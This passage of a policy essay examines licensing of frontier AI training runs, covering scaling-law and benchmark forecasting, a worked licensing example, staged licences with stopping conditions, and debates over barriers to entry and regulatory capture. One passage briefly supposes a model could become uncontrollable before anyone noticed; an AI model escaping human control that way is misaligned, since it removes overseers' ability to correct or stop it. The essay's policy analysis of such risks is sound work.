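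Forecasts from small runs can still mislead. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they found no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Their law held over about one order of magnitude. When they extrapolated further, separate samples of runs gave very different values for the floor E, which largely determines distant predictions. Marin extrapolated successfully over a much longer distance, which may be partly because its starting models were larger. A licensor should therefore ask how many small runs a curve is based on and how carefully the company tuned them.

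Even with good data, different constants can fit the same small runs about equally well but give different predictions for a large one. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) addresses this by finding the best fit and then searching for the highest loss that any acceptable fit would predict. Its test data include 133 runs from Meta's work on Llama 3. A licensor would care more about the lowest plausible loss, because that goes with the most capable model, and could ask for a similar search to find it.

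### Prediction error and benchmark scores

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by its pass rate (the share of attempts that work) on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

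This method works only on problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. This seriously limits how useful it is to a licensor, whose greatest worry may be a task that no small model can do at all.

OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that would have misled forecasters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. The model first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then a case in which a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, probably because they picked up the misleading pattern more readily. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

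Benchmark scores are hard to forecast partly because of how researchers calculate them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation step by step for five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They began with the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of all possible text. On one science quiz, this probability tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed answers, the share fell to about 40%. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

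For example, a small model might give the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%, so it would choose correctly. A larger model might give the correct answer 10% but one of the wrong answers 12%, so it would choose incorrectly. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, and scaling laws for loss do not cover the wrong answers.

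*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, jumped suddenly, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. Models' scores on a common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho used data from two existing projects and accept that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable.

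The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), was more optimistic because it focused on the average error across many tasks. Gadre and colleagues found that they could predict this average, but they left predictions for individual tasks to future work. An average hides surprising results on individual tasks, and a licensing decision may depend on one of them.

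Some later forecasts are better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without predicting loss first, and the results were predictable on several popular benchmarks. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used records from smaller models to forecast the average score on ten benchmarks for models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.62 percentage points, less than half the error of a standard statistical method. But they underestimated the strongest of the larger models, which is more dangerous for a licensor than overestimating them.

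Lourie and colleagues say that models with equal loss tend to have equal capabilities only if they learned from the same data. A company that added many biology papers to its training data could make a model much better at biology without changing overall loss much. Frontier developers usually change their data between generations, so a licensor would need to see how the data planned for the full run differed from the data used in the small runs.

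Sudden changes during training also break the link between loss and particular abilities, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast specific behaviours, such as whether a model will memorise a given passage. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts of when a model will develop induction heads, internal circuits that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The forecasts use a warning signal inside the partly trained model, and come with ranges and a measured rate of false alarms. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a simple ability whose mechanism researchers understand. Before a licensor could use the method, researchers would need to find similar signals for the ability to design pathogens or break into computers.

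### Forecasting what agents can do

Many dangerous tasks take a long series of steps with software tools, which a multiple-choice quiz does not measure. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, looked for a way to forecast agents' performance. They first tested six methods on 38 existing models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on six ordinary benchmarks. Some methods went straight to the score, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. The table gives their typical misses at the frontier, in percentage points:

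| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through users' ratings of chatbots | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from the release date, which reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. But they would give the same forecast for a reckless run and a modest one that finished in the same month. A licensor judging a single run would have to rely more on compute, and forecasts made that way typically miss by 10 to 20 points. The figures come from only a few frontier models, so the ranking of the methods may be partly due to chance.

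Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and chatbot ratings to forecast how well agents would do in January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best tools and instructions. On Cybench, which tests hacking, they predicted 55% and 66%. The gap on SWE-Bench Verified is large because an agent's score depends heavily on the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple set-up, but another team got 62.2% from the same model, a gain of 29 points without extra training compute. Pimpale and colleagues also did not account for giving a model more time to think, and they warned that their forecasts might be too low.

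### From a score to harm

Even with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, officials would still have to decide what the score meant. A model might answer most virology questions correctly but be little help in a laboratory, where people fail for practical reasons. Researchers can measure how much a model helps by comparing the results of people who have access to it with those of people who don't. The difference is called uplift. These studies can take months, and they can only be done once the model exists.

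*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut, using studies of older models to estimate a formula such as

U = β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + …

Here U is the uplift for one kind of harm, BM1 and BM2 are scores on public benchmarks, and each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. Biology and hacking would need separate formulas because they depend on different skills. A licensor could put forecast scores into the formula, but the errors from the first two links would carry over into the third. The new model might also score higher than any in the original studies, and nobody knows whether the relationship still holds in that range. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

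*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that the likelihood of harm depends on a system's capabilities and its propensities, meaning its tendencies to use those capabilities in particular ways. Developers often discover both only after they have built or released a system. Harm also depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to hurt someone, and whether a safeguard or the police stop them. A model that only fifty vetted employees can use poses a very different risk from the same model offered as a free download. An official can control some of these factors by setting conditions on access, without knowing exactly how capable the model will be.

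### An assumption that reverses the decision

Suppose the hypothetical company with 20,000 chips wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. It has already tested two similar models on a set of hazardous tasks. The first, trained with 10^25 operations, completed 20% of them, and the second, trained with 3 × 10^25, completed 35%. The licensor will refuse any run if it expects the resulting model to complete more than 70% of the tasks.

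A score cannot go above 100%, so the company uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + r × log10(C / 10^25)

where p is the score and C is training compute, while s and r are constants that the company gets from its two results. The first gives s = −1.39 and the second gives r = 1.61. At 10^26 operations the right-hand side is 0.22, which corresponds to a score of about 56%. The licensor approves the run.

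Suppose the company has improved its post-training since those two models, and the improvement is equivalent to using five times the compute. The new model will then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26 operations using the old methods, so the forecast rises to about 79% and the licensor refuses the license. The decision changes from approval to refusal when the improvement is equivalent to about 2.4 times the compute, so officials could forecast the loss exactly and still make the wrong decision because they misjudged the post-training.

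Testing error adds to the uncertainty. If each of the two scores came from 100 separate tasks, chance alone would give the first forecast a 95% range of about 31% to 78%. With 1,000 tasks per score, the range would be about 48% to 63%. The company can narrow its forecast by writing more tasks, which is much cheaper than training another large model. But extra tasks would not show whether a logistic curve is the right shape, because two results are too few to test the fit.

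The company could also resolve much of the uncertainty about post-training before the run by applying its new methods to the older model that scored 35%. If the methods help as much as a fivefold increase in compute, that score would rise to about 62%. A licensor should ask for this test because it would otherwise have to rely on a guess. Some uncertainty would remain, because some methods help large models more than small ones and the company may improve its post-training again during the run.

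### A file for the licensor

A licensor could require a file with six parts before deciding whether to grant a license. *Certified Safe* and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill include several of these requirements, but the forecasting evidence suggests that licensors should be stricter about the data behind the predictions.

| Part | What the company supplies | What officials can do before the run |
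|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Ranges for loss and for each hazardous-task score, at every test point and after post-training | Recalculate them and look for the most capable model the data allow |
| Small-run results | All the small runs, including failures, and older models retested with the planned post-training | Repeat a sample |
| Past accuracy | Every earlier forecast the company registered, with the result | Count how often the result fell within the range |
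| Security | Access lists, protections for the weights and results of trial attacks | Inspect the site and try to break in |
| Test points | The amounts of compute at which outsiders will test a saved copy | Check that the tests and testers are ready |
| Stopping conditions | The results that will halt the run, who gives the order and what happens to the weights | Hold a drill |

The company should have to register its small runs before starting them. Otherwise it could train a hundred models and submit only the thirty whose results fit a reassuring curve.

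Officials can learn quite a lot from a short record of forecasts. Suppose a company has registered ten forecasts, each with a range it said had a 90% chance of being right. Even if the 90% figure were accurate, the company would miss at least one about 65% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. A company whose ranges were right only half the time would get nine or more right about 1% of the time. The forecasts have to concern different runs or abilities, because forecasts of ten readings from one run tend to be right or wrong together. A new developer could build a record on smaller models.

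The file could use RAND's five security levels, which are based on how capable an attacker a developer can resist. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A licensor could tie the required level to the top of the forecast range instead of the middle, because the model that thieves could steal might turn out to be at the top.

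Test points are useful only if the tests reveal what the model can do. *Certified Safe* recommends fine-tuning each saved copy before testing it. A copy straight from pre-training may not follow instructions, so a low score could give false reassurance. Testers should also have the tools that users or employees will eventually have. The paper recommends running the least demanding tests very often, more demanding ones less often, and the full set at regular intervals.

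Stopping conditions should be numbers wherever possible. The company's first forecast would put the hazardous-task score at about 37% around day 39, a third of the way through the 117-day run. If the new post-training improves the model as much as five times the compute would, the score would be about 64%. A score of 50% at that point would suggest about 68% for the finished model, just under the licensor's limit, so the company might commit in the file to stop and report at 50%. Partly trained models usually do somewhat worse than finished ones that used the same compute, which is a reason to set the number a little lower.

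### One decision or several

Under a staged licence, the company could train only as far as the next test point and would need a satisfactory result to continue. Smith of RAND and *Certified Safe* both favour something like this. Recent studies support them on one point, finding that results from the run itself improve the forecast.

In August 2026, Li and Liu published a forecast of the loss of a 535-billion-parameter Marin model that was already in training. They used data from four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. By the time 14.61% of the training was complete, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. Without the early data from the large run, their error would have been 0.079, worse than Marin's. Their 90% range contained all 14 later measurements, though these came from a single run. In tests on seven earlier Marin runs, using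 data from the first 20% of training cut the average error for the rest by 56%.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exercise on 682 real training runs. Forecasters, including 11 language models, saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. A score of 0 meant no better than repeating the last measurement, and 1 meant a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely ahead of the best curve-fitting method at 0.62. On rewards from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. No method could reliably identify in advance the runs that later failed.

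Those results suggest that a licensor would have much better early information about pre-training than about reinforcement learning, which can add skills such as coding late in development. A staged licence should therefore also include test points during post-training. Zhao and colleagues also found that showing a language model the results of related runs cut its error in forecasting loss curves by 39%. A licensor that received files from every developer might eventually forecast better than any one of them, provided it could keep the files confidential.

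Staging would help a lot in the worked example. Suppose officials think the 56% and 79% forecasts are equally likely. If they must decide once, before the run, approval has a 50% chance of producing a model above the limit, and refusal has a 50% chance of blocking one below it. With a test on day 39, they would expect a score of either 37% or 64%, and 100 tasks would be enough to tell those apart. The company would lose a third of its compute half the time, for an average loss of about 17%. An earlier first test would reduce the loss further, but officials would have to extrapolate further from the result.

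That expense falls on the developer, which must reserve chips for four months without knowing whether it can use them. On a run costing $100 million, stopping on day 39 would waste about $33 million unless the company could find other work for the hardware. Training can continue while outsiders examine a saved copy, so the chips don't have to sit idle during every test. During a week of testing, the run would advance by about 6%. The licence should specify whether training may continue during tests, because a model close to a stopping condition might go past it in that week.

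Staging has other weaknesses. Officials may still hesitate to stop an expensive run, which is one reason to agree on the stopping scores in advance. An ability could also appear between two test points, as in Avin's scheme. And if the model could already do serious damage inside the company at the first test point, it was a mistake to permit training that far. Staging therefore needs frequent tests and a cautious first stage. A single decision at the start would avoid these problems only if officials refused the run.

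### Should uncertainty count against the applicant?

Belfield would allow a run only if regulators could be assured that the risks were low enough, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. There is a good argument for this, because the harm from wrongly approving a run may be permanent, whereas wrongly refusing one delays a useful model and the company can apply again with better evidence. Developers also know more about their models than officials do, so they should have to produce the evidence. If doubt favoured approval, companies would benefit from not investigating what their models might become.

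The argument depends on how bad the two mistakes are. Let q be the chance that the model will exceed the limit, H the harm if it does and G the benefit if it does not. Refusal is the better choice when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × G, or

q > G / (G + H)

In the worked example, testing error alone leaves about an 11% chance that the true trend exceeds 70%, before any allowance for better post-training. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, officials should refuse any run with a chance above about 5%, including this one. If the harm would be five times the benefit, the cut-off is about 17% and they should approve it.

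The argument against refusing a license because of doubt uses the same formula. Nobody can measure H for a model that does not exist, and q depends on choices such as the shape of the curve and the value of post-training. If the licensor assumes that post-training is worth five times the compute, q rises from 11% to about 69%. Two careful officials could read the same file and reach opposite decisions, and either could use technical language to justify a decision made for other reasons. Every application for a large run will also leave some uncertainty. If that is enough to refuse a license, the licensor can refuse any of them, and applicants cannot tell what would satisfy the licensor.

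Officials could answer much of this objection by publishing their assumptions and applying them to every applicant until the next revision. These would include the list of hazardous tasks, the allowance for improvement from post-training, and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding the limit. Setting them would still require judgement, but a company could calculate whether it would qualify before applying, and critics could check whether officials had treated any applicant more leniently.

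It also matters whether the applicant could have reduced the uncertainty. A company that tested its older models on 100 tasks when it could have used 1,000, or did not try its new post-training on those models, should wait until it has done that work. Some doubts can be resolved only by the run itself. In those cases, scheduling an earlier test during the run is usually better than refusing the license, as long as the part of the run before that test is safe enough to allow.

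Supporters of a ban on superintelligence may reject that condition. If they think a model could become uncontrollable before anyone noticed, no test point comes early enough, and they should refuse any run with a meaningful chance of producing such a model. Their position is consistent, but current forecasting methods cannot be used to estimate that chance for a particular run. Officials who took this view would refuse runs because of their beliefs about AI in general, and almost nothing in an applicant's file could change their decision.

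## Barriers to entry and regulatory capture

A good forecasting file takes money and staff to prepare, and the officials who judge it need expert knowledge and a good deal of discretion. Critics of training licences therefore commonly object that they would create a barrier to entry, a cost to newcomers that shields companies already in the market. Critics also commonly warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, or some other private interest, instead of the public. The two problems can arise separately. Licences could shut out newcomers even if no company had lobbied for them, and companies could capture a licensor to get weaker rules. Critics often combine the two objections by accusing large AI companies of wanting licences to keep out rivals.

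### How licences could shut out newcomers

One objection to licensing is that it would add fixed costs and delay, which would weigh most heavily on small companies. Fewer companies would then build the most capable models, and this concentration would make AI more dangerous or harm the public in other ways.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared licensing to nuclear non-proliferation in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build state-of-the-art models, and that governments could not enforce it for long because training keeps getting cheaper.

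They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, took 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days to train. At the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimated the actual cost at under $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. A government could make data centres report their largest customers, but as training costs fell, it would need increasingly intrusive surveillance and more help from other countries. They conceded that requiring licences only for models above a compute threshold might be easier to enforce, but argued that it would help for a few years at most.

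Costs have probably fallen faster than their example implied. A 44-fold drop in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, whereas Ho and colleagues later estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year. But Falcon was well behind GPT-4, so its low cost was not evidence that a small developer could reach the frontier. A few years might also be useful if governments used them to prepare.

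The two halves of their case are in some tension. If training becomes too cheap to police, licences cannot confine the industry to a few companies for long. Licences might still shut out small developers at first and later fail to stop dangerous ones. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, an undated blog post, adds that a licence would discourage developers who respect the rules and reward those who ignore them.

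Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose non-proliferation, which means controlling who builds AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, their main answer to catastrophic risks was resilience, which means spreading defences across society. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they called non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. In 2023 they had mainly argued that licensing would not work. They now accept that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into similar restrictions, though they still expect these to have serious drawbacks and to be less effective than resilience.

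### Pricing an application and a delay

Suppose a license application costs $5 million, including additional small training runs, outside testers and security drills. It would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. The expense would barely affect a large company but might stop a small one from going ahead.

Licensing delays can cost much more. Suppose a training run takes four months and chip rental is its only cost. A company that has already rented the chips and waits six months for a licensing decision spends as much on idle chips as it would on one and a half runs.

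| Cost | $500 million run | $10 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Application | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (50%) |
| Six months of idle chips | $750 million (150%) | $15 million (150%) |
| The same wait, if other work covers 90% of the rent | $75 million (15%) | $1.5 million (15%) |

Chips left idle during the wait would cost both companies the same share of their budgets, but the large company can probably use most of its chips to serve customers in the meantime. A newcomer without a product may have nothing else to run on its chips. If so, the application and the wait together add 16% to the large company's costs and 200% to the newcomer's.

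A company could avoid most of the cost of idle chips by applying for a licence before renting them, but it would still lose time. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, they improve about 2.4-fold in six months. A rival that started after a six-month wait could then match a $500 million run for about $204 million, and the waiting company could use the same improvements only if the licensor let it update its plan. No company would fall behind its competitors if all had to wait equally long, so the greater danger for newcomers is waiting longer than their rivals. According to *Certified Safe*, companies that seek approval often are likely to get faster decisions and to need less evidence, which favours older and larger producers even without any lobbying.

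*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) compares AI licensing with drug approval. It cites one study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.14 billion, and another that found that makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from incumbents. The drug figure overstates the cost of a licence because it covers all research and development. It also includes trials of a finished product, which a training licence would not require.

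Regulators can approve applications faster as they gain experience. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the number of approvals rose. But Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. An AI licensor under pressure to help newcomers could also lower its standard of evidence.

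### Would a high threshold spare newcomers?

Supporters of licensing reply that most newcomers would never need a licence. At the low end of Anderljung and colleagues' estimate, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. A $10 million run would therefore reach only 10^25 operations, and a threshold of 10^26 would exempt it. A company just above the threshold would pay 5% extra for the application.

On one view, the cost of training already keeps small companies away from the frontier, so a licence would add little to that barrier. An economist whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." *Certified Safe* describes the burden on newcomers as one of the easier problems to solve, since the government could subsidise their applications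 and give them extra help. Newcomers that reach the frontier are rarely small. In May 2024 investors valued Elon Musk's xAI, then about a year old, at $24 billion.

This reply works well at 10^26 operations but badly at 10^25, the threshold for ControlAI's training licence and the Sanders–Casar pause. The $10 million run is right at that lower threshold, so the $5 million application would add 50% to its cost. The application would also become more expensive relative to training as chips improved. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that computing performance per dollar doubles about every two years. At that rate, the same run might cost $2.5 million after four years, half the price of the application.

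The author also worries that, as the cost of a given capability falls, the regulator would have to deal with anyone who owned a few chips. But much of that saving would come from better algorithms, so training the cheaper model would take far fewer operations and fall below a fixed threshold. Small developers would need licences for such models only if officials lowered the threshold.

A high licensing threshold protects newcomers only as long as regulators are willing to exempt their models. Once a small company can build a model that helps people make pathogens, regulators must either leave that model unlicensed or burden the company with licensing requirements. Subsidies or fees proportional to the size of the training run would reduce this burden. A 1% fee on a $10 million run would be $100,000, but the developer would still have to pay for testing and security.

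Under a bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, companies running generative AI platforms would have needed a licence to operate only if they had enough users and sales to count as dominant, according to Guha and colleagues. They use OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, to show that a company does not need market power to release a transformative model. A rule tied to market power would exempt newcomers from licensing but could miss such a model.

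### Does concentration make AI more dangerous?

Kapoor and Narayanan listed several dangers of concentration. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same tool, a person it rejects may be unable to get a job anywhere. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could influence the opinions of many users.

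The dangers Kapoor and Narayanan describe arise when a few models have most of the customers, which can happen without licences. They noted that thousands of apps already relied on GPT-3.5 in 2023. Their argument needs evidence that licensing would make concentration noticeably worse. If licences were required only for training runs costing more than $100 million, the effect would probably be small. A lower threshold could do real damage, because cheaper models from many developers give customers an alternative.

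Defenders of open models also object to licensing on safety grounds. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, a blog post from March 2024, credits the open-source community with most of the recent progress in AI safety. It calls prior approval "massively onerous" and proposes that regulation favour new entrants, since spreading power over AI seems safer than concentrating it. But it supports independent auditors for the leading companies.

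Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in a July 2023 essay that strict licensing would concentrate power and make it harder for society to defend itself. Guha and colleagues cite his essay when they point out that openness has helped people find and fix cybersecurity problems. They add that much of what outsiders know about large models comes from open research, so a rule that burdens this research could leave regulators knowing less.

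It is hard to measure how much safety progress came from open models, but outsiders can clearly study a model more closely when they have its weights. A training licence would not take away models that people have already downloaded, and it need not stop a licensed company from publishing more. However, independent researchers would depend on licence holders for new open models near the frontier. Licence conditions might also discourage companies from publishing weights, as the release criteria in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have done. The case for openness is weaker if a model has a truly dangerous ability, because nobody can recall published weights once that ability is discovered.

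Free-market critics object to having to ask permission at all. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is good evidence of serious harm. Wei and colleagues list him and Neil Chilson among the writers who have warned of regulatory capture in AI policy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* warns that lawmakers may adopt ambitious proposals, including licences for advanced AI, before they understand the problem. Waiting for evidence makes sense when people can repair the harm afterwards, but less so for the catastrophes that most licensing proposals aim to prevent.

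### Matching the licence to the danger

Higher costs for newcomers might be acceptable if licences made people much safer. Guha and colleagues, most of them lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, doubt that they would. They say an AI regulation may do little about the harm it is meant to prevent, or may serve one public goal, such as safety, at the expense of another, such as competition.

Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example of the first problem. In an exercise at MIT, students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots named four possible pathogens and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave much the same pointers. They suggest that governments might do more good by controlling laboratories and the supply of materials.

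The comparison used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about newer models, and a training licence is meant for models more capable than any yet built. A licensor should still ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already do, and whether a less burdensome rule would reduce that danger. For example, a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA would apply whether someone got the instructions from a licensed model, an unlicensed one or a library.

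Standards are also hard to set because nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer builds it, whereas car makers can design crash tests around common accidents. Developers also keep changing their models, and officials must decide which changes need a new licence. The FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has some experience with this problem. It is exploring agreements that let a manufacturer make specified updates under the original approval. A training licence could similarly list permitted changes to the plan, which would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that a company might have to reapply for trivial features.

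Guha and colleagues also look at occupational licensing, where the evidence is mixed. Service improved in some health professions after governments began to license them, but other studies found diminishing gains in quality as requirements grew stricter. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations. Licensing doctors is only loosely comparable to licensing training runs, but these findings are a reason to begin with the few requirements that matter most, such as security and tests during training.

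### How companies could capture a licensor

Leading AI companies asked for licensing in 2023. Critics who warn of regulatory capture argue that if Congress agreed, officials would depend on these companies for expertise. The companies would then shape the standards, and the rules would serve them instead of the public.

Regulators' need for expertise is the best-supported part of the argument about capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI regulation as prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise seek advice from people who have it, many of whom work for the companies those officials are supposed to regulate.

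Governments struggle to hire AI experts. According to *Certified Safe*, about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9% of all people with doctorates. The paper models its proposed agency on an aircraft certification service that employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. An AI licensor would handle far fewer applications, and *Certified Safe* suggests it could save staff by using automated tests from more trusted developers. But those developers would then be helping to write tests that they and their competitors had to pass.

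If officials adopt one company's in-house tests, that company could gain an advantage without corrupting anyone, because its models and staff are already prepared for the tests while its rivals have to adapt. The tests might also be the best available, so an outsider could not infer capture from the choice alone.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as a whole, worries about lobbying from outside the technology industry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often found ways to benefit from existing rules. But AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities, health-care providers and many other groups, and they might all lobby a central regulator for protection.

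Most of these groups would care more about how people use AI than about how companies train it. Still, a licensor with broad powers could attach conditions about use, and a profession could lobby for a condition that stopped models from doing the profession's work. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licences in health care. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the licensor to severe dangers, as Romney's bill would have limited its review office to five kinds of risk.

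### What experts said about industry influence

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies try to influence American policy. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying alone does not meet this definition, and neither does a harmful law that companies did not influence.

In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two authors then independently sorted the answers into categories.

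Most interviewees feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or no rules. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening or would work. One, an economist, thought a regulatory barrier meant little beside a billion-dollar training run. The other thought AI developers had no reason to seek such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is out of date, since the leading companies now have large businesses to protect.

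Interviewees most often mentioned these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and working with academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

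Companies can set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which legislators may then adopt as the standard. They can also shift the debate to technical details, where they know more than anyone else. One congressional expert compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Other interviewees described companies warning that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. The Hoover Institution notes that President Trump later gave a similar reason for withdrawing a stricter draft of his June 2026 order, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership, though this does not show that companies persuaded him.

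Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, giving 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy goes against it. The sample was small and not random, and Wei interviewed them before the United States had any law on general-purpose AI to enforce. These limits make the study weak evidence of how often companies succeed in influencing policy, though it is good evidence of how they try.

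A later study of news articles about large AI events identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The methods were similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show what companies attempted in public, but it misses private meetings and cannot easily show whether a law would have been different without the companies' efforts.

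### What companies asked for, and what they opposed

Altman's and Microsoft's 2023 calls for licensing fit the classic theory of capture, in which established companies seek heavy regulation to block new ones. The moats blog post notes that Altman testified a few weeks after a Google memo leaked containing the line "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." The blogger argued that a licence would create one. The timing is suggestive, but Altman had also asked Congress to exempt startups and open-source projects, which a company that wanted to block them would have had no reason to do.

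OpenAI also sought lighter regulation in Europe. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to read the rules on high-risk, general-purpose systems narrowly. According to *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong forum post, OpenAI wanted to keep GPT out of the high-risk category and its strict legal duties. Two of Wei's interviewees cited the French company Mistral as an example. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company.

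In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, while Anthropic favoured it, according to The Signal (2024). The bill did not require a licence, but it would have made developers take safety measures, such as including a way to shut a model down. The three companies' opposition does not quite disprove the theory that they wanted protection from small rivals, because the bill's $100 million cost threshold would have exempted those rivals. It does show that the companies would fight a binding rule much milder than a licence when it applied to them.

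In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Its June 2026 plan accepted mandatory testing but would not have let the testers block a release. When the government asked OpenAI to limit a launch that month, Altman called the limit "bad news" when he announced it, the Center for American Progress reports.

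Anthropic has been more consistent. *Certified Safe* lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a supporter of approval regulation in 2023, and the company's 2026 plan would have let the government block a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's leaders may believe such rules are necessary, may expect to meet them more easily than their competitors, or both. The company's public positions cannot show which motive matters more.

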